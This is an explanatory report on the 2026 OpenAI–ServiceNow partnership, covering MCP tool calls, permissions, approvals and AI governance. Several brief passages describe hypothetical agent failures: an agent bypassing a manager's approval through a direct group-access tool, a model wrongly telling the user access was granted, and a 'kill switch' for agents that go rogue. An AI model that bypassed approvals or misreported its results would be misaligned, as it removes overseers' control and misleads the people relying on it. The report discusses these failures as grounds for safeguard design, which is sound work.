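# The expanded partnership between OpenAI and ServiceNow

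## What OpenAI and ServiceNow sell, and how companies use both

On 28 October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it was expanding the partnership it began with ServiceNow in January. ServiceNow is a Californian company whose software large organisations use to handle repairs, requests and approvals. More of OpenAI's models and agents (software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) will go into ServiceNow's products, and people will be able to use ServiceNow's processes from inside OpenAI's applications. ServiceNow will also give all its employees two of OpenAI's agents, ChatGPT Work and Codex.

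### ServiceNow's platform

ServiceNow sells to public and private organisations, and its products are much less well known than ChatGPT.

An insurance company employee opens her laptop and the screen stays black. She reports the fault through a web page or a chat window, and ServiceNow's software creates an incident, which is a record of something that has stopped working, with a number, a time, her name, a description and a status. The software routes the incident using rules the company wrote beforehand. A dead laptop in the Leeds office goes to the hardware team there, while software may reset a forgotten password without involving a technician. The technician finds that the laptop's main circuit board has failed and requests a replacement laptop. The software sends the purchase to the employee's manager for approval, and also to the finance department if it is above a certain price. Once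 the purchase is approved, the technician hands over the new laptop, the software updates the records to show who has it and what happened to the old one, and the technician closes the incident.

A workflow is a defined sequence of steps, approvals and record changes that takes a piece of work from request to completion. A company can design a workflow for replacing broken laptops once, then run it every time a laptop breaks. Each step is simple, but a large employer may have thousands of such requests open at once, many involving several departments, and an auditor may want to know a year later who approved a particular purchase.

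The technician also had to know the laptop's model and age, whether it was still under warranty, and what software the employee would need on the new one. An organisation keeps facts like these in its configuration management database (CMDB), the inventory of its equipment and software. A good CMDB also shows how the items depend on one another, which matters far more for a server than for a laptop. If a server fails, a technician who can see which applications run on it knows which departments have lost service. ServiceNow's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, describes the company's product for running IT infrastructure as keeping a single record of all such items.

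The CMDB and the list of open incidents are both systems of record, databases that an organisation treats as the authoritative account of some matter. If a technician's private spreadsheet lists the laptop in Leeds and the CMDB lists it in York, the company goes by the CMDB until somebody corrects it. Other departments have their own systems of record, such as those for payroll or customer accounts. ServiceNow told its shareholders in April 2026 that it had begun as a system of record, and that more than 90% of its customers now used several of its workflows.

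ServiceNow also sells workflow products for human resources, legal work, finance, supply chains, buildings, customer service and computer security, along with tools that customers can use to build their own workflows. The 10-K gives the example of a new employee, who needs computer accounts, a payroll entry, a building pass and compliance checks. These tasks belong to different departments, which may rarely communicate with each other. A single workflow across all of them means the employee doesn't have to contact each one separately.

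ServiceNow already has AI products of its own. Now Assist, the AI layer of its platform, can sort incoming incidents, summarise them and suggest a fix. Customers can run it on ServiceNow's language models or connect models from other companies. ServiceNow also supplies thousands of ready-made AI agents.

*ServiceNow launches conversational interface to its service desk* (Gillin, 2026) describes Flow, a newer product that lets employees make requests by chatting in Slack or Microsoft Teams. In ServiceNow's demonstration, an employee asks about company holidays and gets an answer with a link to the source document. The employee then reports trouble getting into a human resources system, and Flow offers to open an incident and collects the details. The demonstration also shows Flow handling a fault in a virtual private network, the secure connection that staff use from outside the office. Flow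 sends instructions, checks whether access has been restored, and requests a manager's approval if the next step needs it. Once a support worker has solved a new kind of problem, an IT manager can turn the solution into an automated workflow with one click.

ServiceNow gave this demonstration on the day it launched the product, so it shows how the process is meant to work but not how often real employees complete it. Gillin also says the product is for companies that had avoided this type of software because it was too complicated. Setting up a full ServiceNow system usually takes a project in which people map out the organisation's rules and enter them, whereas ServiceNow says a team can have Flow running in a day.

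### OpenAI's products for business

OpenAI sells to businesses in two main ways. It lets programmers use its models inside their own software, and it sells finished applications for employees.

Programmers use the models through an application programming interface, or API. Their software sends text or images to a model over the internet and gets the model's output back. Software companies usually use the API to put a model inside their own products, and the people using those products may see no sign of OpenAI. At OpenAI's developer conference on 6 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 4 million developers had built with its technology and that the API was handling 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*).

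ChatGPT Enterprise is the edition of ChatGPT that organisations buy for their staff. For a long time it was mostly a chat window where an employee asked something, read the reply and did the rest of the work herself. The newer products do more of that work.

Codex, an agent for writing, changing and reviewing software, was the first of them to reach general release. OpenAI released it at the same October 2025 conference, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks*. A programmer can give Codex a fault to repair and look over the changes afterwards. Many of its users are not programmers. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that Samsung Electronics would give Codex to its staff, it suggested that employees use it to build internal tools and websites and to automate routine work. The company said Codex had more than 5 million weekly users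 across technical and non-technical jobs.

ChatGPT Work came next. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work*, reported the launch on 10 July 2026 and described the product as an agentic interface within ChatGPT. It does roughly for office work what Codex does for code. An employee can ask for a briefing before a meeting, and ChatGPT Work goes through the relevant emails, calendar entries and shared files to write it. Uber, one of the larger buyers, tried it with 1,000 people and began offering it to more than 30,000 on 22 October 2026. OpenAI announced the wider rollout six days before the ServiceNow expansion.

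OpenAI's most recent product is dots, which it introduced in September 2026 as a way to delegate ongoing work. A dot is an agent that keeps working after the conversation ends, whereas ChatGPT Work takes an assignment and returns a result. Salesforce (2026), which sells software for managing sales and customers, says in the announcement of its own partnership with OpenAI that dots can run around the clock on live sales data, guide a team through its day and flag the customer conversations that need attention.

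### Models that answer and agents that act

Codex, ChatGPT Work and dots are all agents, a word with a loose sense and a stricter one. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and ServiceNow partner to embed AI agents across business software* defines AI agents as software that can take actions on behalf of humans. This definition is broad enough to include an automatic out-of-office reply. In the stricter sense, an agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools. Older automation doesn't choose its steps. A script that resets a password, for example, runs the same commands in the same order every time and stops if something unexpected happens.

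A tool here is any operation that the agent's software can perform outside the model, such as searching the incident list, looking up a device or submitting a purchase request. The model receives the goal and a description of the available tools, then produces an instruction to use one of them, with the details filled in. The model can't carry out the instruction itself, so a company has to connect it to software that can. That software carries out the instruction and returns the result, the model reads the result and produces the next instruction, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the agent has to ask a person.

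Suppose the employee types on her phone that she needs a replacement laptop. A model that only answers questions can explain the company's policy and point her to the right form. An agent can look up which machine she has, open the incident, request the replacement and tell her that the request is waiting for her manager. A wrong answer may waste ten minutes of her time on the wrong form, while a wrong action may lead the company to order a laptop for somebody else.

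A workflow can also include an agent or be started by one. A company might fix the order of approvals for every purchase but have an agent first work out what the employee wants. Or an agent might decide that a request calls for the replacement workflow and start it, and its fixed steps then run as usual.

### Why the two kinds of product meet

People report faults in their own words rather than in the categories of a form. An employee is likely to write that her computer has died and she is presenting to a client at two. A language model can interpret that well, recognising the hardware failure and its urgency, and inferring that a spare computer by lunchtime would help her more than a repair by Friday.

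The model cannot determine from her message alone which laptop she has, whether the Leeds office has a spare, who her manager is this month or how much that manager may spend. Some of these facts change daily, so training a model on them would not help for long. The workflow system stores them, along with the rules about who may do what and the approvals that others have already given.

This division of labour is central to ServiceNow's case to investors. ServiceNow argues in its 10-K that AI models can find patterns and make recommendations but cannot "independently execute transactions", get requests approved, change official records or keep work within a company's rules. The word "independently" matters because a model can do many of these things when it runs as an agent with the right connections and permissions. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells those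 connections and permissions, along with the record-keeping.

OpenAI (2026) described the arrangement in much the same way when it announced the partnership in January. GPT-5.2, its model at the time, would add context to an employee's request and decide what should happen next, while ServiceNow's platform would move the work through approvals and updates until it was done. OpenAI's examples were an employee who wants to see her benefits and a customer problem that needs senior attention. The model would also summarise incidents, search across a company's systems and help administrators turn written descriptions into workflows.

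A company can connect the products in two ways. Employees can start in ServiceNow, where an OpenAI model interprets what they type, or start in ChatGPT and trigger a ServiceNow workflow from there. Many organisations already pay for both but use them separately, with ChatGPT for drafting and research and ServiceNow for anything that needs a record or a signature.

### How widely companies use each

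ServiceNow had about 8,800 customers at the end of 2025, including more than 85% of the Fortune 500. Its subscription revenue for the year was $12.9 billion, or nearly $1.5 million per customer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $4.11 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 20.5% more than a year earlier. OpenAI said in January 2026 that businesses run more than 80 billion workflows a year on ServiceNow. That is about 9 million per customer, so the figure presumably counts every run of a workflow, including the many that no person looks at.

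OpenAI has far more business customers than ServiceNow, and on the whole they must be far smaller. It had more than 1 million in January 2026 and named Walmart, Target, PayPal and Morgan Stanley among them. Given ServiceNow's share of the Fortune 500, the two companies probably have most of their largest American customers in common. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to Salesforce, but that number includes people who use it at home, so it is a poor measure of use at work.

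## What the January and October 2026 agreements say

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI and ServiceNow announced an agreement to put more of OpenAI's models inside ServiceNow's platform. On 28 October, they extended it to cover OpenAI's agents and ServiceNow's own workforce, and added a connection from ChatGPT and Codex into ServiceNow.

### What was new in January

ServiceNow's customers could already choose OpenAI's models before January. In its January statement, OpenAI described uses such as summarising incidents, but ServiceNow's press release lists these as things customers could already do. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily think the agreement created these features.

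The agreement raised OpenAI's standing among ServiceNow's model suppliers. It also added newer models, including GPT-5.2, help from OpenAI's technical staff, and work on two features that ServiceNow still had to build, one for voice and one for operating older computer systems. Both companies called the agreement "multi-year". Tech Newsday reported a three-year term, which would run to about January 2029.

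OpenAI became "a preferred intelligence capability", a phrase neither company defined. A preferred supplier usually gets some kind of favourable treatment. Its product might be the default, or the one that salespeople recommend first. The phrase leaves room for other suppliers, and Amit Zavery, ServiceNow's president and chief operating officer, said in the same release that companies need several leading AI firms working together. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own partnership with ServiceNow.

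The 80 billion workflows a year that OpenAI mentioned are the total for ServiceNow's whole platform, and OpenAI did not say how many would involve its models. Anthropic uses the same figure to describe its own partnership with ServiceNow.

Both companies named GPT-5.2, but only as an example, so the agreement doesn't seem to tie customers to one version. ServiceNow gave the pace of new model releases as a reason for working together, because large companies need help keeping their workflows up to date. A company that builds its own connection to a model has to test its workflows again when it moves to a newer one. If the model comes as part of ServiceNow's platform, ServiceNow can do much of that testing once for all its customers.

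New models arrived quickly. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*, reported that ChatGPT Work ran on GPT-5.6 when it came out in July. By 22 October, when Uber began offering it to all its staff, OpenAI was promising them models such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Voice and computer use

ServiceNow's assistants could already handle spoken questions by converting them to text. In such a system, one program transcribes what the caller says, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and another program may read the reply aloud. Each step takes time, and the transcript loses the caller's tone of voice. If the caller and the company use different languages, a person or program also has to translate.

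A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly. ServiceNow gave the example of a person who speaks in her preferred language to an agent that answers at once, opens a case, starts an approval and arranges what happens next. The company expects shorter delays and less loss of meaning. The incident is still a written record, so the agent would have to write down the caller's problem for the technician. If the agent mishears a laptop's serial number, the record can contain the wrong number.

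The other feature, computer use, is for systems that agents can't easily reach. An agent normally works through tools, which need some way for one program to send instructions to another. Many older systems have only a screen and a keyboard, because their designers expected a person to use them. A computer-use model gets a picture of the screen and decides where to click and what to type.

Suppose the insurance company with the broken laptop keeps its warranty records in a decades-old program on a mainframe, a large central computer. A technician has to open that program, find the laptop and copy the expiry date into ServiceNow. A computer-use model could do this without anyone rewriting the old program, but working through screens is slow, and the model may make mistakes when a button moves or an unexpected message appears. ServiceNow named mainframes, email and chat as targets, and also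 wants to turn loosely organised documents into data that its workflows can use.

Neither real-time voice agents nor computer use was ready in January. ServiceNow said it was "working toward" the voice agents. It wrote about computer use mostly in the present tense, but Constellation Research's *ServiceNow expands OpenAI partnership* describes only plans to use computer-use models. Neither company gave a release date for either feature.

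ServiceNow also warned in its release that the partnership could run into delays and unexpected costs, and that sales might not justify the investment. American public companies routinely include such warnings when they announce future products. The warning matters more for voice and computer use than for incident summaries, which customers could already get.

### Engineers and oversight

Under the January agreement, OpenAI's technical advisers work with ServiceNow's engineers. ServiceNow promised customers custom AI products with "no bespoke development required". IT Brief UK reported that ServiceNow's forward deployed engineering team would deliver the custom work. Forward deployed engineers work for the supplier but inside the customer's systems, adapting a product to how that customer operates.

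The promise probably means the customer's programmers won't have to build the connection. ServiceNow's engineers would still have to learn how the insurance company approves purchases, for example, and deal with any unusual rules. Neither company said in January whether customers would pay extra for this help.

ServiceNow remained responsible for supervising the models. Its AI Control Tower, a product for monitoring and governing AI, is supposed to show customers which models run in which workflows, what data and systems the models use, and how their actions are carried out.

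### The October expansion

OpenAI said the October expansion should make it easier for businesses to build applications, resolve IT requests and deal with security issues. In January the companies had spoken more broadly of IT, finance, sales, human resources and any other department, without singling out security work.

#### ServiceNow inside ChatGPT

OpenAI said a new ServiceNow integration would bring business context and workflow actions into ChatGPT. The context would let ChatGPT tell an employee how old her laptop is, and the actions would let her request another in the same conversation.

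This removes a step for an employee who already has ChatGPT open. It could also help people who rarely use ServiceNow and don't know which of its forms they need. The benefit is smaller for a technician who spends all day in ServiceNow and wants to see a long list of incidents at once.

OpenAI said it would also connect ServiceNow workflows with Codex. A programmer might, for instance, start from an incident about a fault in an internal application, have Codex prepare a fix, and update the incident without leaving Codex. This would be most useful where programmers already rely on ServiceNow to track faults and approve changes.

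#### OpenAI's agents inside ServiceNow

In January OpenAI offered models. In October it offered models and agents, for workflows "from development to security".

A software company that buys access to a model usually writes the rest of the agent itself, deciding what information the model receives, which tools it can use and when a person has to step in. If the company uses somebody else's agent, some of those decisions have already been made. For a security alert, ServiceNow could ask an OpenAI model to summarise the evidence and then follow its own fixed procedure. Or it could hand the investigation to an OpenAI agent, which would choose what to look at next. ServiceNow could still limit what the agent can change, but OpenAI would supply more of the software.

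#### ChatGPT Work and Codex for ServiceNow's staff

OpenAI said ServiceNow would "expand" ChatGPT Work and Codex to its employees, which suggests that some already used them. A company profile in ServiceNow's January release lists more than 20,500 employees, but the revenue it gives is for 2022, so the headcount may be just as old and the current number higher.

According to Revell, ChatGPT Work could connect at its July launch to Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. It could also run scheduled tasks in the background. For example, someone in ServiceNow's finance department might have it collect figures from several files every Monday and draft a report.

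Under this part of the expansion, ServiceNow will use OpenAI's finished products as well as build on its models. Its staff could also try the new ChatGPT integration on their own IT requests and find faults before many customers do. The announcement that all employees will have access does not show how many will use the products every week or how much work the products will save.

#### What customers could use on the day

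OpenAI described all three parts of the expansion in the future tense. Six days earlier, by contrast, it had said that ChatGPT Work would start reaching Uber's whole workforce that same day.

The three parts also differed in how much already existed. ChatGPT Work and Codex were finished products that other companies already used, so ServiceNow mainly had to give its employees access and set rules for their use. The integration with ChatGPT was new. Adding OpenAI's agents to ServiceNow's products probably takes longest, because ServiceNow has to fit them into software that thousands of customers have set up in their own ways.

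### The two announcements side by side

The October expansion covered more products and more groups of users than the January agreement.

| | January agreement | October expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 20 January 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
| Direction of integration | OpenAI models into ServiceNow | OpenAI models and agents into ServiceNow; ServiceNow context and workflows into ChatGPT and Codex |
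| OpenAI products and models | GPT-5.2 and computer-use models | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex |
| Intended users | ServiceNow's customers | Businesses using ServiceNow, ChatGPT or Codex; all ServiceNow employees |
| Available at the time | OpenAI models for questions, summaries, search and building workflows | ChatGPT Work and Codex as separate products |
| Planned or in development | Speech-to-speech voice agents and computer use | The ChatGPT integration, more OpenAI technology in ServiceNow products, and the rollout to all ServiceNow staff |

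### Price, volume and exclusivity

Tech Newsday reported that the January deal included a revenue commitment from ServiceNow to OpenAI and that it depended on customers using OpenAI's models inside ServiceNow's products. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and their January statements contain no price, minimum purchase or mention of the commitment.

A revenue commitment could work in at least two ways. Suppose ServiceNow expected its customers to use $100 million worth of OpenAI's models over three years, but they used only $60 million. If ServiceNow had guaranteed the full amount, it would owe OpenAI the other $40 million. If it had agreed to pay only for what customers used, OpenAI would receive just the $60 million. Tech Newsday describes both a commitment and a dependence on use, which could fit either arrangement or a mixture of the two.

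The published terms don't show whether ServiceNow guaranteed a minimum purchase. If it did, it would have a reason to steer its customers towards OpenAI's models. It might make them the default or include them in a package at no extra charge, which would give "preferred" a practical meaning.

Neither company claimed in January that the agreement was exclusive, and both work with each other's competitors. ServiceNow's customers, for example, can use Claude in their workflows. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI announced an expanded partnership with Salesforce that has much the same parts as the ServiceNow one: Salesforce's workflows become available in ChatGPT and dots, Salesforce builds more products with OpenAI's models, and its staff use ChatGPT and Codex more.

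## How a request passes between ChatGPT and ServiceNow

ServiceNow launched Action Fabric in May 2026, before the October expansion. This layer of its platform lets outside AI agents look up records and run workflows under ServiceNow's permissions. ServiceNow's *Action Fabric* page lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the agents that can connect.

The integration that OpenAI promised in October probably uses Action Fabric too. Claude's connection does, according to Anthropic's *ServiceNow* page, and Salesforce uses its own similar server for its ChatGPT plugin. OpenAI announced what the integration would do, and ServiceNow's general documentation, most of it from June 2026, explains how any outside application connects. The finished integration may differ in details such as which tools come ready to use.

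### The Model Context Protocol

Outside applications reach Action Fabric mainly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which ServiceNow's *MCP Tool Access* guide describes as an open standard introduced by Anthropic. ChatGPT is the MCP client, which is the application that contains the AI model, and ServiceNow runs the MCP server, which is the software that offers tools.

When ChatGPT connects, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. ChatGPT gives this list to its model along with the user's message. If the model selects a tool, the server runs it and returns the result.

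MCP is a shared standard, so each product has to support it only once. Connecting five AI applications to twenty business systems means adding MCP support to 25 products instead of building as many as 100 separate connections.

ServiceNow's FAQ for administrators says the client passes the tool list to its own model, which chooses a tool by reading the descriptions. An article for customers by Ashley Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, instead says the agent sends its intention in ordinary language and the server chooses the tool. The FAQ is closer to how MCP works, so OpenAI's model makes the choice, and a ServiceNow customer influences it mainly by deciding which tools to offer and describing them well.

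### An employee asks for access to a finance database

Suppose an analyst at the insurance company has to check last quarter's claims payments for an audit. The payments are in a finance database that she can't open, so she types into ChatGPT that she needs read access until the end of the month.

#### Signing in

An administrator must first register ChatGPT with the company's ServiceNow system. ServiceNow doesn't let AI applications register themselves, so that a person decides which ones may connect.

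The first time the analyst uses the connection, her browser opens a ServiceNow page, where she signs in with her usual account. ServiceNow then issues ChatGPT a token, a credential that lets it act for her without having her password. This method follows the common OAuth 2.0 standard. Every tool call ChatGPT makes for her runs under her ServiceNow identity, with her permissions.

When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to sign in. ServiceNow tells administrators to create a separate account for such an agent and sign in to it once during setup. The agent then has that account's permissions, which may be wider or narrower than those of the person it is helping. This could matter for OpenAI's dots.

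#### Choosing a tool

The company has set up a server with three tools: one finds a database by name, one submits an access request, and one checks a request's status. The analyst wrote only "the finance database", but the company has several. The model might look up the matches and ask her which one she means, or it might pick one without checking with her.

ServiceNow advises administrators to explain in each tool's description what the tool does and when to use it. In one of its examples, the description of a tool that retrieves an incident by number includes a warning not to use it for general searches. Administrators need to describe inputs just as clearly. Another ServiceNow example is a custom tool that lists a team's incidents between two dates. The tool can't infer the team or the dates, so the model has to find them in the conversation or ask the user.

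Once the analyst has confirmed the database, the model produces a tool call. A simplified version, with invented names, might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "submit_access_request",
  "arguments": {
    "database": "Claims Payments",
    "access_level": "read",
    "end_date": "2026-12-31",
    "reason": "Audit of last quarter's payments"
  }
}
```

The model chose these four values. If it had written "read and write" for the access level, the call would still have been valid, and the manager would have had to notice the mistake. The inputs don't include the analyst's name because ServiceNow can take it from her sign-in. Leaving it out also prevents the model from submitting a request in somebody else's name.

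#### Checking permission

ServiceNow's software then checks whether AI agents may use this tool and whether the analyst may use it. These checks follow fixed rules, so a persuasive message from the model can't change the outcome.

ServiceNow blocks AI agents from running any workflow until an administrator adds a rule that allows it. It also checks the analyst's role and any restrictions on particular records or fields, and it refuses whatever the rules don't expressly permit. She may well be allowed to request access to a database that she can't open.

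If both checks succeed, the tool creates the request and returns something like this:

```json
{
  "request_number": "REQ0048213",
  "status": "Awaiting manager approval"
}
```

ChatGPT's model turns the result into a sentence for the analyst, which should say that the request is waiting for her manager. If the sentence says instead that she now has access, the record in ServiceNow is still right, and she will discover the error when she can't open the database.

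#### Waiting for the manager

According to ServiceNow's FAQ, workflows with an approval or a waiting step can't be used as MCP tools. A manager may take two days to approve a request, and an MCP tool can't wait that long. Snyder, however, writes that outside agents can run workflows from start to finish, "including approvals".

Both can be true if the tool only creates the request and the new record starts the approval workflow. ServiceNow's platform already works this way for incidents. According to the press release for Action Fabric (ServiceNow, 2026), a new incident triggers the customer's rules, assigns the work and starts the timers for promised response times. An access request could trigger an approval in the same way.

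The remaining steps don't need a language model. A fixed rule identifies the manager, who approves or refuses the request as usual. After approval, another automated step can add the analyst to the group allowed to read the database, or ServiceNow can assign the job to a database administrator. An expiry step can remove her from the group on 31 December.

The approval protects the database only if the agent cannot bypass it. If the company also gave the agent a tool that added people to the group directly, the model might use it, and the manager would never see the request.

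#### Finding out the result

By the time the manager approves, ChatGPT's call to ServiceNow has already ended. MCP calls return a single result and, in Snyder's description, keep no lasting context. The analyst could learn of the approval from a ServiceNow email, or she could ask ChatGPT, which would call the status tool. A scheduled task in ChatGPT Work could also check the request every morning.

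ServiceNow keeps the request, the analyst's reason and the manager's decision. A customer that uses AI Gateway, the part of AI Control Tower that supervises MCP traffic, also gets a log tracing each tool call to the agent and application that made it. ServiceNow recommends the gateway for live systems, but a connection can work without it.

### Ready-made and custom servers

ServiceNow's simplest MCP server, the Quickstart Server, has up to four tools, which look up and summarise incidents and cases (a case is typically a request from a customer or a question for human resources). None of them changes a record, so if a company had set up only this server, an employee could use ChatGPT to read the incident about her broken laptop but not to request a new one.

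ServiceNow also makes servers for particular kinds of work. In June it offered one for managing incidents and one for handling alerts from IT equipment, and its product page now also lists one for the CMDB. A customer can connect to these without building anything, but they probably wouldn't cover the analyst's request, which depends on the insurance company's own databases and approval rules.

For work like that, an administrator builds a custom server in ServiceNow's MCP Server Console, choosing from several types of tool.

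| Type of tool | What an outside agent can do with it | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist skills | Use one of more than 50 AI functions, such as summarising an incident | December 2025 |
| Knowledge Graph | Ask how people, equipment and services relate to one another | May 2026 |
| Subflows and actions | Run short parts of a workflow that finish without waiting | May 2026 |
| Scripted REST endpoints | Run the customer's own code to read, create or update records | May 2026 |

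Before the May release, outside agents could query ServiceNow's data and use its AI skills, but people had to switch to ServiceNow's own products to run a workflow. The release let outside agents run workflows too, but a customer has to open each one to AI separately, and many of the most useful ones contain an approval, so they need a separate tool to start them. Techzine's *The UI is dead, long live the agent* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it welcomes tens of thousands of existing workflows as all "now suddenly available to AI agents".

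ServiceNow recommends a small server for each purpose, such as one for IT and another for human resources. The client gives its model the full list of tools, so a long list costs more to process, slows the reply and makes a wrong choice more likely. Two tools with similar descriptions can also confuse the model. Administrators need to be careful when editing a tool, because the change applies on every server that uses it.

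Employees at one company with ServiceNow in ChatGPT might therefore only be able to read incidents, while those at another could order equipment and request access to databases.

### Calling ServiceNow's programming interface directly

A customer can also connect software to ServiceNow without MCP. ServiceNow's Table API lets a program read and write records if the program's account has permission. For the analyst's request, a programmer could build a web form with a menu of databases and write code that creates the request from the analyst's answers. The code would do the same thing every time, which would make it easy to test. Snyder recommends this approach for well-defined jobs that don't need AI.

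MCP suits requests that people phrase in many different ways. The analyst doesn't have to find the form, and the company can add another tool without rewriting ChatGPT's side of the connection. But the model may sometimes choose the wrong tool or fill in the wrong value.

ChatGPT can also use the Table API. *ChatGPT for ServiceNow* (Nugraha, 2026) describes building a customised version of ChatGPT that calls the API directly. This avoids ServiceNow's charges for AI features and lets the developer decide exactly which tables ChatGPT can reach, but the developer also has to maintain the sign-in, handle errors and build the safeguards. Nugraha works for eesel AI, whose support agent competes with ServiceNow's AI products, but is frank about the method's drawbacks.

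Some customers build their own MCP server on top of the Table API. ServiceNow advises against this for live systems. ServiceNow's permission rules would still protect the records, but the customer would lose the Knowledge Graph, the Now Assist skills and ServiceNow's controls over which tools agents can use. The customer would also have to fix security faults without ServiceNow's support.

Snyder adds that such a server writes to tables "without workflow context". This is only partly convincing, because any customer rules triggered by creating an incident should normally also run when the incident arrives through the Table API. The stronger argument for ServiceNow's console is that the customer doesn't have to build and maintain the controls. ServiceNow says an administrator can set up the console in minutes, while building a server that is ready for live use takes months. But ServiceNow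 is comparing its own product with the alternative, and its estimate for the console presumably leaves out the time needed to design good tools.

### Limits, subscriptions and the location of data

Even a custom server has limits on what it can change. Snyder describes the scripted tools as offering full CRUD (creating, reading, updating and deleting records), but ServiceNow's FAQ lists only the GET, POST and PUT methods, which programmers normally use for reading, creating and updating. An agent may therefore be unable to delete records through the standard route.

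ChatGPT also restricts which actions a request can trigger. Nugraha reported in September that changing data through a custom MCP connection was still in testing and worked only on the web, for customers with Business, Enterprise or Edu plans. Individuals on the Pro plan could only read data. OpenAI may set different rules for the integration it announced in October, since customers won't have to build that connection themselves.

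The customer also needs a recent version of ServiceNow and a subscription that includes its AI features. Snyder lists Zurich Patch 9 and Australia Patch 2 as the minimum versions. ServiceNow includes the MCP server in every Now Assist and AI Native package, although using the tools can add charges. ChatGPT requires a separate subscription.

Using the connection also sends company data to OpenAI. Its model has to read each tool result to write a reply, so the name of the analyst's database and the status of her request leave ServiceNow. If she asked ChatGPT to summarise an incident, the technicians' notes might too.

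According to Nugraha, ServiceNow's documentation for the MCP Server Console warns that data leaves the customer's own ServiceNow system for a central one, which may be in another region or on another company's cloud. Nugraha adds that ServiceNow uses the inputs to develop its models unless the customer opts out. The insurance company would need to check both points before letting employees use the connection for claims that contain medical details.

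AI Gateway can block sensitive data that has a recognisable pattern, such as credit card and social security numbers, before it is sent. A technician's note that a named customer has cancer has no such pattern, so the company would do better to keep it out of the tool's results.

### ServiceNow sends a security weakness to OpenAI

When work begins in ServiceNow, the simplest arrangement is for a ServiceNow workflow to call an OpenAI model through the API. The workflow's rules determine when to call the model and what to do with its reply.

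Action Fabric adds two other ways for ServiceNow's agents to get outside help. They can act as MCP clients and use tools in other systems, such as the code-hosting service GitHub. They can also hand a whole task to another company's agent through a protocol called Agent2Agent (A2A). An A2A task can run for a long time and involve several exchanges between the agents, which suits an investigation better than a single tool call. But the other agent has to support A2A, and AI Gateway doesn't yet supervise A2A traffic.

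OpenAI already sells its own security products. Its *Daybreak* page presents them as a loop, from finding a weakness to proving that it is gone. The page isn't about ServiceNow, but the two companies' products could work together.

Suppose a scanner finds that the insurance company's claims website uses an old piece of shared code that an attacker could exploit to read other customers' documents. ServiceNow creates a record of the weakness, then uses fixed rules to match the affected server to its CMDB entry, find the team that owns it and set a deadline based on the scanner's severity score.

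The workflow then gathers context for the model, which might include the scanner's description, the version of the shared code, and a list of the applications that depend on the server. It should leave out passwords and customers' documents, which the model doesn't need. If the CMDB wrongly lists the server as closed to the internet, the model may classify the problem as one that can wait.

The model's judgement matters most at the next step, when it assesses whether an attacker could reach the weakness and proposes a fix. The fix might be a newer version of the shared code, along with a small change to the website's upload page so that it works with that version.

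ServiceNow's record doesn't contain the website's code, so an agent needs access to GitHub to write that change. Codex could do this part. *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI's security version of Codex checks new code changes and prepares fixes for people to review.

A programmer reads the proposed fix and runs the website's tests. If the tests show that customers can no longer upload photographs of damaged cars, the programmer sends the fix back and Codex tries again. Once the programmer is satisfied, ServiceNow's change workflow sends the website's owner an approval request and schedules the update for Sunday night, when few people make claims.

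Ordinary deployment software installs the approved version, and the scanner checks the website again. If the weakness is gone, a fixed rule closes the record. Otherwise, it stays open, even if the model reported that its fix would work.

The company might decide that some fixes don't need approval, such as those for a test server with no customer data. A fixed rule could identify these servers from the CMDB. If the company instead used the model to classify fixes as low-risk, the model's output would determine when a person had to check its work.

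## Whether the two companies are partners or future rivals

OpenAI provides the models in the partnership, and ServiceNow provides the workflows. Some people think the companies will continue to need each other because each has something the other lacks. Others think OpenAI will gradually take over ServiceNow's work, first by becoming the place where employees make requests and then by building the simpler workflows itself.

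Executives at both companies argue, at least in public, that the two are partners. The view that they will become rivals is held mostly by investors, who have expressed it mainly by selling ServiceNow's shares.

### Why the companies might need each other

ServiceNow's executives argue that better models make its product more necessary. "Every business and industry needs a harness for AI," Gina Mastantuono, the company's president and chief financial officer, said in an interview, according to EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Finance Chief Urges Companies to Set Rules for AI Use*. Mastantuono also denied that AI is disrupting the software that large companies buy.

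Bill McDermott, the chief executive, makes the same argument more colourfully. *We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue* (Moore, 2026) quotes him as offering to take companies "from AI chaos to AI discipline". Such chaos could arise if the insurance company's claims department buys one agent, finance buys another, and a few enthusiasts in IT build six more. If one of them starts paying claims twice, somebody has to know it exists before they can stop it. ServiceNow sells both the list of agents and the switch to stop them in its AI Control Tower.

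In January, Amit Zavery, ServiceNow's chief operating officer, said the two companies' technologies together let AI act in real companies, "not sandboxes". A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system, where mistakes do no harm. If a model wrongly closes an incident in a live system, the claims website may stay broken all weekend because the technicians think somebody has fixed it.

OpenAI's executives have said much the same. "Enterprises want OpenAI intelligence applied directly into ServiceNow workflows," Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told Tech Newsday in January. Taken at face value, this means customers asked for OpenAI's models inside ServiceNow, not for an OpenAI product to replace it.

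Executives who have just signed a deal will praise their partner, so their statements are not good evidence of what either company plans for five years from now. Their argument still has merit, even though they are not impartial. After ten years, the insurance company's ServiceNow system may hold rules recorded nowhere else, such as who approves purchases when the Leeds manager is on leave, or which servers nobody may restart in the last week of the month. A more capable model could not deduce these rules. An auditor may also prefer a record from a separate system, because an agent that records its own work could repeat its mistakes in the record.

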